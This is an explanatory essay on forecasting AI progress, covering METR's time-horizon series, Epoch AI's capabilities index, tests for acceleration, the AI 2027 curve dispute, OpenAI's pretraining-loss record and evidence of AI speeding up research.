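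Failed predictions of AGI are weak evidence that it is still far off, because every prediction that has already come due would have failed even if AGI were going to be built tomorrow. A forecaster who has already counted the years since 1956 as failed trials would also be counting much the same evidence twice.

A fairer test would include predictions that came true. Davidson suggested collecting technologies that people predicted between about 1850 and 1920 and sounded crazy at the time, then calculating what share of them were eventually developed. He also wanted to test whether his method would have given roughly the right probabilities for what people in 1920 expected of the twentieth century.

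## Can benchmark scores stand in for AI progress?

Davidson's count of failures does not change as AI learns new tasks, and AI has hardly affected world output so far. Forecasters who want a series that moves when AI improves have turned to *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks measure AI itself, so forecasters don't have to decide whether a computer resembles a brain or whether AGI resembles electricity. However, benchmark records are much shorter. METR's time-horizon series begins in 2019, while Roodman had twelve thousand years of data on world output.

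Any one benchmark covers even less time, because leading models tend to reach near-perfect scores within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. In March 2023 GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but 1% on a mock version of the AIME, a much harder American competition. By August 2025 GPT-5 was scoring about 90% on the mock AIME. GSM8K scores had almost no room to rise over that period, and mock AIME scores would have shown almost no progress before it. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody can forecast scores on the tests that will challenge the AIs of 2035, because those tests do not exist yet.

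A longer series needs a single scale for easy and hard tests. METR uses the time people need to do a task. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) gets its scale from statistics alone.

### From timed work to a time horizon

METR's original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies 30 times faster takes eight hours. Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 timed attempts by skilled professionals, totaling 2,529 hours. They used the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as each task's length, and estimated the length of tasks nobody had timed.

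Each AI then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. AIs succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to that decline:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task and *β* sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* = *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the time horizon. With a horizon of two hours and a *β* of 1, an AI has an 80% chance of completing a 30-minute task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

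When AIs can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. At the horizon, an AI succeeds about half the time overall, but its success rate varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then estimated at 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

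### Joining tests that few models share

The ECI uses a similar curve without any human times:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope *α* is high when a benchmark's problems are all about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then brings a large gain in score. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from every score it can collect. One version used 1,123 results for 147 models on 39 benchmarks.

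Most models have scores on only some of the tests, so the method relies on models with scores on more than one test to link them. Suppose *α* is 1 for two tests. On the easy one, model A scores 27% and model B scores 73%, which the formula converts into a gap of two units. On the hard one, B scores 27% and model C scores 73%, another two-unit gap. C is therefore four units ahead of A, though they have no test in common. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 links models from 2023 with scores on GSM8K to models from 2025 with scores on the mock AIME in this way.

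*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, presents this stitching as a way to compare models across long periods. Epoch AI fixes the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations. A point on the index has no meaning outside it, whereas an hour of work is easy to picture. But the ECI covers mathematics, general knowledge and writing as well as software.

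### One history on three scales

The ECI of the leading models rises roughly linearly over time, while their time horizon rises exponentially. These may be the same trend measured in two ways. The logarithm of the horizon has the same role in METR's formula as capability has in the ECI, so a steady rise in the ECI corresponds to repeated doubling of the time horizon. The table shows four invented models, released a year apart.

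| Year | Capability index | Time horizon | Score on one benchmark |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100 | 15 minutes | 5% |
| 2 | 110 | 1 hour | 27% |
| 3 | 120 | 4 hours | 73% |
| 4 | 130 | 16 hours | 95% |

The models rank in the same order in every column, but the yearly gains follow different patterns. The index gains 10 points each year. The horizon gains 45 minutes, then 3 hours, then 12 hours. The benchmark score gains 22 points, then 46, then 22. Depending on the column, a forecaster could call progress steady, accelerating or already slowing.

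Real figures raise the same difficulty. METR estimated a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for its successor, Opus 4.6. Measured in hours, that step is larger than the whole distance from zero to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, it is one and a quarter, compared with about thirteen between GPT-2's two seconds and Opus 4.5. Doublings seem much closer to what most people mean by progress, but the data show only which model is better, so the forecaster has to choose how to measure the difference.

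Even equal numbers of doublings in task length may not be equal steps in difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each of METR's 228 current tasks was for AI from the results of 26 AIs. They then compared this difficulty with how long each task took a person. Difficulty was nearly constant for tasks that took a person between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. On all twelve of their measures, their curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's kind of curve did.

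The time people take to read may help explain the flat stretch. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on 5–15 minute tasks, people spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This time would make a task longer without making it harder for an AI.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially. When they rescaled their own estimates of the AIs' general ability on the suite, the results almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. METR's graph may therefore be a good record of ability even where its hours are wrong. The suite has no tasks longer than about 30 hours, so nobody knows whether doubling a task's length beyond that point will make it slightly or much harder for an AI.

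The ECI's units also depend on the assumption that scores follow a logistic curve. On every benchmark, this formula treats a rise from 50% to 73% as the same gain in capability as a rise from 88% to 95%. Another curve might fit the scores about as well but space the models differently.

### Tests built around today's models

Benchmark designers have little use for a test that every model passes or that none will pass for a decade. In a post for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa, a main author of the time-horizon study, says that METR mostly makes tasks that models can't yet do but might manage in one or two years. Designers' expectations about AI progress therefore help shape the data series that forecasters use to predict it.

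METR's January 2026 revision of its task suite shows how much the choice of tasks can affect scores. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The estimated horizon of a GPT-4 version from November 2023 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. The gap between the two unchanged models grew from 16-fold to 59-fold, or from four doublings to nearly six. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, and it considers the new suite an improvement.

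The mix of tests also affects the ECI. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an overall score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. If designers publish many new mathematics tests in a year when developers are training their models heavily on mathematics, the index can rise faster even if the pace of progress elsewhere stays the same.

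The slope *α* corrects for benchmarks that are unusually sensitive to small gains, but only if all the benchmarks follow the same basic curve. When the ECI and the time horizon appear to speed up together, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated measurements, because both rely heavily on tests of coding and multi-step reasoning.

### Disputes over METR's hours

Nathan Witkin, probably the harshest critic of the time-horizon series, argues in *Against the METR graph* that the series provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. METR's tasks have clear instructions and involve no other people, and a single mistake rarely has serious consequences. On the messier half of the tasks lasting a minute or more, no model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time.

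Kwa and colleagues reported the messiness problem themselves, and found that success rose at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks. This is a reasonable defence of the trend, though not of the level of performance, and it is incomplete because a program could score even the messy tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works best on tasks that a program can score. When METR later judged AI work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring, performance dropped substantially.

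Witkin's most serious objection is to METR's measurements of how long tasks take people. He estimates that METR had about three successful attempts per task. It recruited people mainly through its employees' contacts and paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed, but only the fastest person on each task earned the largest bonus. In a separate test on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A "five-hour task" might therefore take someone who knows the project an hour. METR agrees that its times probably overstate how long an expert needs, and advises readers to think of a new hire or a freelancer instead.

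If the time given for every task were too long by the same factor, the growth rate would not change. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, which would delay any forecast by less than two years at one doubling every seven months. Witkin replies that the errors are probably uneven, because expertise may shorten long tasks far more than short ones. Kwa answers that the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, so even uneven errors would not change the doubling time much. That range is about 13 doublings, and a tenfold error only at the long end would remove about a quarter of them, so growth would still be exponential but noticeably slower.

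METR also has the least data on long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks of between one and four hours, the range the leading models moved through in 2025. The January revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31. Alexander Barry, in an analysis for METR (2026), calculated that about 80% of the researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. Since the longest recorded times are the most likely to be too high, he thought correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by around 30%, though he could not rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

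Barry also altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its horizon fell from twelve hours to nine. The extra passes lowered the horizon because METR fits one curve to all the tasks. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Leaving out the public tasks, whose solutions a model might have seen in training, lowered the horizon to just over seven hours. Most other models' horizons moved by only 5–10%, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. Barry suspected that a handful of tasks on which Opus 4.6 did especially well explained the difference. He considered task selection the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

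The 50% standard is easier to defend as a measurement than as a description of useful work. METR finds that the tasks AIs complete 80% of the time are four to six times shorter than those they complete 50% of the time, but that both lengths have doubled at almost the same rate. Some work needs success rates of 98% or more. If *β* is 1, the curve puts the 98% horizon at one forty-ninth of the 50% horizon, so an AI with a 50% horizon of twelve hours has a 98% horizon of about 15 minutes. That figure is unreliable because AIs occasionally fail trivial tasks. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones.

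These objections make any single model's horizon very uncertain, as METR accepts. Its first estimate for Opus 4.5 had a 95% range from under two hours to over twenty, and Kwa writes that he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5. The objections are much weaker against the claim that horizons have grown enormously since GPT-2, because no plausible error in timing people could explain the difference between two seconds and several hours.

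### Which horizon counts as automation?

Kwa and colleagues at METR chose one working month as their threshold for two reasons. New employees start to be useful after about a month, so an AI with that horizon might be able to learn a job's context as they do. They also cite the researcher Richard Ngo, who argued that an AI able to outperform most experts given a month to work would surpass people at building large applications, founding companies and making scientific discoveries. Ngo's standard is much more demanding because it covers all kinds of knowledge work and requires beating experts, while METR's requires finishing half of a set of software and research tasks.

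Raising the threshold for automation delays the forecast date surprisingly little if time horizons grow exponentially. Moving it from a month to a year adds 3.6 doublings, or about two years at one doubling every seven months. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds roughly another 16 months. These estimates hold only if horizons keep doubling at a fixed rate and some horizon, however long, is enough for automation.

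Neither assumption is safe. An AI that could do any task a person can might have an infinite horizon, in which case the doublings must eventually come faster. Kwa reports that changing the setting for this speed-up in a well-known AI Futures Project model can move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050. He also doubts that a three-year horizon has a clear meaning. Most projects that long involve working with other people, and no task in METR's suite requires the AI to consult anyone.

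Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software, and about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the work people can hand over. An AI that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix.

In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's tests with much longer tasks and some that require more judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. METR had models design new AI evaluations, but its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at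 scoring philosophical arguments.

Epoch AI has used its own staff's jobs to test the gap between benchmark scores and real work. Its researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his job and found that AI failed every task he gave it, though he expected this to change by the end of the decade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) extended the experiment to other regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to find the relevant context themselves, and people grade the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. The leading models scored 65% on average.

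A month later, newer models still fell short. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. One small research organisation is a narrow sample of the economy, but its results show that a model can lead the index without meeting an employer's expectations.

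Forecasters who want to know when AI will automate research could measure directly how much it speeds up researchers. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered only one task and did not compare either model with working unaided. Repeating it with each new model would give forecasters a series of direct measurements of research speed-up, but that series could not start before 2026.

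## Has AI progress departed from its own earlier trend?

Forecasters who extend the ECI or time horizon trend have to decide how far back their data should start. If AI progress sped up in 2024, including earlier data will make them predict progress that is too slow. If it didn't, using only data from 2024 onward may lead them to mistake a run of strong releases for a new rate and forecast dates that are too early.

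### Testing for a bend

The simplest test compares a straight line with a line that bends once:

score = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − t₀)

Here *t* is time and *t₀* is the date of the bend. The slope is *b* before that date and *b* + *c* after it. The bent line can never fit worse, because setting *c* to zero turns it back into the straight one. Statisticians therefore add a penalty for each extra parameter. Two common scores are

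AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

where *L* is how probable the fitted line makes the data, *k* is the number of parameters and *n* is the number of data points. Lower scores are better.

Epoch AI ran this test on ECI data up to December 2025. From 149 models, the researchers kept the 17 that had set a new record. They then tried 5,000 dates for the bend and chose the one that fit best, 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 afterwards. The bent line has four parameters and the straight line has two, so the bent line's penalty is 4 points larger under AIC and 5.7 points larger under BIC with 17 data points. Before these penalties, the bent line fit better by about 9 points, which is more than either difference.

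This is decent evidence of a speed-up, but its size and date are very uncertain. When the researchers resampled the models and refitted the line, the 90% range was 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the bend. The penalty is also rather lenient, since it counts the date as one parameter even though the researchers picked the best of 5,000 dates. They compared the bent line only with a straight one, so a curve that steepens gradually might have fit just as well.

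### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, compares more curves and judges them by how well they predict later data.

| Curve | What it assumes about yearly gains |
|---|---|
| Straight line | They stay the same |
| Reasoning split | Reasoning models and other models each have their own constant rate |
| Piecewise line | They change once, if BIC favours a bend |
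| Log-augmented line | They rise, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | They rise by the same amount each year |
| Power law | They rise as a power of time |
| Exponential | They rise by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | They rise without limit as a fixed date approaches |

The researchers fitted these curves to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index they built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another from WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. A straight line through the logarithm of the time horizon means a fixed doubling time, so any faster curve means the doubling time shrinks.

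For each measure, they fitted every curve to the earliest few models, forecast the later ones, then added one more data point and repeated. The ECI test starts with models up to June 2024. They decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly on forecasts up to six months ahead, because there would have been too little data to check longer ones.

The reasoning split did best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Reasoning models started at a higher level than the others and then improved roughly two to three times as fast. The broad conclusions held under four different ways of selecting the data points, including one that keeps frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

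A single straight line gave the best predictions only for WeirdML V2. On this benchmark, models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, a setting developers have not focused on in training. But the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break in the trend.

The researchers also checked how easily the ranking changed when they left out some of the data. Epoch AI could reject a single straight line on three measures, but it could not settle on a growth rate because several of the accelerating curves fit almost as well as the best one. This uncertainty matters more for long forecasts, because a bent line and a hyperbola can give similar predictions for six months but differ by decades on when AI reaches some distant threshold.

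The winning curve also relies on some hindsight. Nobody in June 2024 could have fitted a line to reasoning models, because none had come out. The test shows that the split describes the break well, but not that a forecaster could have predicted it.

Epoch AI is also cautious about what caused the acceleration. Around the time reasoning models appeared, developers also let models compute for longer and used more reinforcement learning. The three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well, so other skills may not have sped up as much.

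### Two estimates from one index

In September 2026 Epoch AI published separate ECI lines for reasoning models and the rest. The rates differ somewhat from those of the bent line:

| | Bent line | Separate lines |
|---|---:|---:|
| First model in the trend | December 2021 | March 2023 (GPT-4) |
| Slower rate, points a year | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Faster rate, points a year | 15.5 | 14.2 |
| Speed-up | 1.9-fold | 2.2-fold |

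Much of the difference between estimates of the slower rate comes from where each series starts. GPT-4 scored 126, far above earlier models, and almost a year later the record had risen by less than half a point. A line that begins with GPT-4 therefore starts high and climbs slowly, while one that begins in 2021 includes the steep rise to GPT-4.

The two methods also handle a sudden jump differently. When the first reasoning models appeared, their line was already almost five points above the line for other models, or about nine months of progress at the slower rate. The two pieces of a bent line have to meet, so it can only reach the higher level by steepening earlier. This may be why Epoch AI's bend comes five months before the first reasoning model. The separate lines cross in about February 2024 if extended backwards.

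Neither analysis shows a further speed-up among public models in 2026. By mid-August the record was 162.5, below the reasoning line's 164.5. The 166 that Lee reported for GPT-6 Astra this autumn is also within Epoch AI's projected range.

### Faster doublings

METR's time horizon measurements suggest that AI progress has kept speeding up. In METR's original series, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days. On the study's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours.

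A doubling time for a single year depends on a handful of models. Kwa and colleagues had calculated 143 days for 2024, not 185. Some of the speed-up that year may also come from measuring ability in minutes of task length. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks lasting between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. METR's original figures rose from about five minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to 39 minutes for o1 in December 2024, so most of that rise was in the range where a small gain in ability adds many minutes. This effect can't explain the doublings since then, which are all above 30 minutes.

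Errors in the human times seem less likely to have produced the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the calculation with those errors included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain, since a consistent error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. METR's most skilled recruits may also have worked on the hardest tasks, which would bias the doubling time, and the check couldn't rule this out.

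Forecasters also have to be careful when combining results from different sets of tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours on the older tasks in late 2025. Growth from that level to 27 hours in a year would mean a doubling every five months instead of every 3.6 months.

The choice of window now makes a large difference to the forecast. Getting from 27 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes

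log₂(167 / 27) = 2.6 doublings

That is about nine months at the recent rate and 18 months at the older one. Counting from November 2026, an AI would reach a month-long horizon in about September 2027 or June 2028.

Cotra, who now works at METR, faced this choice in January 2026. The older trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her median to 24 because recent progress might be faster. Weeks later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range from 5 to 66. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), published in March, called that forecast much too conservative, and Cotra guessed over 100 hours instead. METR's figure of 27 hours is closer to her January forecast, but it comes from harder tasks, so it can't reliably show which forecast was better.

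### The dispute over AI 2027's curve

A forecaster who thinks the doublings will keep getting faster needs a different curve. METR had compared several on models released up to March 2025, and found that an exponential fit much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But the scenario *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, drew partly on a "superexponential" curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes *D* months, all the doublings together take

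D × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10 × D

so the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the first doubling time. The table applies this to a starting horizon of 27 hours.

| Horizon to reach | Months at a fixed 7-month doubling | Months at a fixed 3.6-month doubling | Months if the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one 10% less |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One working month (167 hours) | 18 | 9 | 9 |
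| One working year (2,000 hours) | 43 | 22 | 17 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 67 | 34 | 23 |
| Infinite | never | never | 36 |

For a month-long task, the choice of window affects the forecast far more than the choice of curve. For a ten-year task, the choice of curve shifts the forecast by almost a year, and only the accelerating curve ever reaches infinity.

In a June 2025 critique of the *AI 2027* forecast, the blogger titotal objected that the date when the forecast's time horizon becomes infinite barely depends on what AI can do today. The formula for that date doesn't include the starting horizon, so if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite in under four years whether it starts at an hour or a second. titotal also objected that the curve doesn't match METR's past data. Extended backwards from a one-hour horizon in early 2025, with the next doubling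 taking 4.5 months, the curve puts GPT-2's two-second horizon in 2017, two years before OpenAI released that model.

In reply, Eli Lifland, one of the forecast's authors, accepted some corrections but defended the general shape, arguing that an AI able to do any human task would have an infinite horizon. This is a reasonable argument that doublings must speed up at some point, but it isn't a reason to choose 10% or to think the speedup has already begun.

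Cotra gives a more concrete reason to expect it. Nobody can usefully split an hour of debugging among several people, but a project of a month or a year can usually be divided into smaller jobs. If AIs could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might manage a project of any size by assigning the pieces to others. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because teams do better when everyone understands the whole project, and dividing up a six-month project well enough might take two months.

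Early results fell below the *AI 2027* curve. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, it could do 25-minute tasks with 80% reliability. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a discussion thread, pointed out that the superexponential curve reached four hours at that reliability by the end of the year. Opus 4.5's five-hour horizon at 50% reliability implies roughly an hour at 80%, so the best models fell well short.

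The same team's later AI Futures Model makes the change in doubling time an adjustable setting. Kwa found that the model's forecast dates depend heavily on that setting, so the model did not end the dispute over the curve.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026 OpenAI released a series that doesn't depend on benchmarks or on how long people take. *Pretraining* is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before developers train it further to reason or to act as an assistant. *Log-perplexity*, or loss, measures how badly it predicts:

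loss = average of −ln p

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 to 47%.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should use pretraining loss as a common measure, because most other techniques make use of intelligence that comes from pretraining. OpenAI tested 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend to the results. In their fit, loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

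The factor of seven is so large partly because a straight line from 2022 to early 2026 averages a steep fall in loss and a long plateau. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a summary by overfeed.news, gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, which came out a year later. The rate in 2026 is only about twice that fall of 0.08 in a year. Loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

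Some of the plateau might not be real. After GPT-4, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so the change could hide some progress if OpenAI didn't correct for it. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of text is small.

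If the plateau is real, the accelerations of 2024 and 2026 have different causes. Benchmark scores rose faster while OpenAI's pretraining barely changed, so at least at OpenAI the gains must have come mainly from later training and from letting models compute for longer. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Vladimir Ivanov separates these gains from those of pretraining for models that anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, the ECI rises about half as fast (range 35% to 75%) as the overall record for such models. Ivanov is unsure whether this also holds for the leading companies' private models.

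OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take five months at the 2026 rate and almost three years at the earlier rate. But the 2026 rate is based on less than a year of data.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

Public scores record progress only when a company releases a model. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data, including measurements of unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI's contribution to research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

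The comparison period falls almost entirely after the April 2024 bend that Epoch AI found. METR's doubling therefore comes on top of the earlier acceleration, but it does not appear in the public ECI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) explains how both results can be right. With public models alone, someone could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, which Anthropic first released only to selected organisations, and otherwise kept its old pace. Adding Anthropic's internal models gives a speed-up of about 1.9-fold on the ECI.

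Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The 80% figure is especially uncertain because it requires an estimate of how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI's help.

The result still surprised the AI Futures Project. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which equals 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the project's model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. They estimate that AI research is now five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although the time horizon had fallen behind the scenario's curve in 2025.

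They then kept only the model's simulated histories that matched the new estimate. In the median history, AI that can replace a company's whole research staff arrives in February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of just 1.2-fold in May 2026, the date moved later. Extending the recent pace with no further acceleration gives July or September 2027, and most of their other simple methods give late 2027 to mid-2028. All the authors now expect such AI in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This is a large revision to base mainly on one report, whose own range for the speed-up begins at 1.3-fold.

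### A new rate, a one-off gain or AI research by AI?

The 2024 speed-up could be a one-off gain. When companies devote only a small share of their computation to reinforcement learning, they can increase that share much faster than their total computation. Raising it from 1% to 50% is a fifty-fold increase, but after that it can at most double. Further growth then has to come from more total computation or better methods. The 2026 fall in pretraining loss suggests that developers have found another source of gains, which might also run out.

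Alternatively, the faster rate may last because developers keep finding new sources of progress. If AI is finding them, the rate should continue to rise. OpenAI says AI could conceivably bring an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

The ECI would help tell these possibilities apart within about a year. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models reaches 170 at the end of 2026, with a 90% range of 166 to 176. The record at the end of 2027 will be about 184 if the pace of 14 points a year continues, about 176 if it returns to the slower rate, and about 198 if it doubles. Those scores are just far enough apart to distinguish, provided that companies don't start holding back their best models for longer.

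A rising rate would not prove that AI caused the rise, since companies are also adding chips and staff. Asking employees how much AI helps them is a poor way to find out. In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR learned little about the level of risk from a staff survey because of the small sample, the wording of the questions and people's difficulty in judging such effects. Experiments that give researchers the same task with and without AI would be better evidence, as would records of how much computation and staff time each advance took.

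It also matters whether AI improves at choosing what to research. As Newsroom America notes, reinforcement learning is hard to apply to such choices because success is hard to define or slow to confirm. If AI speeds up coding and experiments but not those choices, people will still have to make them, which could limit the acceleration. Pretraining figures from other companies would show whether the sharp fall of 2026 is limited to OpenAI. Mowshowitz has called on Anthropic and Google to publish theirs, and even figures that can't be compared between companies would show whether each company's trend has changed.

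## How do forecasters justify a choice, and how does the choice bias the result?

Forecasters who extend METR's time horizon trend disagree about whether to start the trend in 2019 or 2024. An economist who extends two centuries of growth would not use METR's data. The table compares the main approaches, whose future dates range from 2027 to after 2100.

| Approach | Series | Window | Form | Threshold | Result |
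|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent growth | Output per person | Since 1820 | Exponential | Economic transformation | Not before 2100 |
| Roodman's model | GWP | 10,000 BCE to 2019 | Hyperbolic, with random shocks | Infinite output | Median 2047 |
| Hanson's growth modes | GWP, and animal brain size before that | Since 550 million BC | Sequence of exponentials | Start of a faster mode | 2067 or 2075 (1976 or 1996 by another count) |
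| Milestones | Major events per year | About ten billion years | Hyperbolic | Infinite rate of events | 2029 |
| Cotra's anchors | Affordable computation, adjusted for better algorithms | Recent decades | Exponential, slowing later | 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP | Median 2052 |
| Davidson's count of failures | Years, researchers and computation spent on AI | 1956 to 2020 | Modified Laplace rule | First success | AGI: 8% by 2036, 20% by 2100 |
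| Electricity | Years from first use to large gains | 1881 to the 1920s | Fixed delay | Large productivity gains | 2052 or 2062 |
| Time horizon | Length of software tasks | Since 2019, or recent models only | Exponential | One working month | 2028 or 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | Speed of AI research | 2024 to 2026 | Simulated feedback loop | AI replaces a company's research staff | Median February 2027 |

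These dates are for different events. An AI that can finish a month-long software task may still be unable to replace a research staff, and neither ability would guarantee explosive economic growth. The ECI has no row because no particular score marks the arrival of AGI. Sarma and colleagues report that framing a survey question differently can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same.

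### Reasons for preferring one history

Forecasters give five main reasons for choosing a particular historical trend or reference class: it has a causal link to AI, it contains many cases, its data are good, the forecast barely changes when the inputs change slightly, or the method predicted data not used to build it. A choice that does well on one of these criteria often does badly on another.

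Davidson had to choose between more relevant reference classes and ones with more data. His best data were for mathematical conjectures, the class he thought least relevant, while the class of inventions that transformed work and society has at most two members.

Adding cases can also lower the quality of the data. Roodman added thousands of years of data by starting in 10,000 BCE, but the early figures are little better than guesses. Davidson refit the model and showed that its forecast for this century depends on including such unreliable data.

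Good data may measure the wrong thing. METR scores its tasks automatically, which makes it easy to compare models fairly. Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, which is closer to what an employer wants but requires human graders.

A forecast's stability is reassuring only if the forecast can still change for good reasons. Davidson's estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 changed little when he assumed two breakthroughs instead of one, but no amount of AI progress would have raised it either. A forecast based on time horizons can shift by months after a single model release, partly because it takes AI progress into account.

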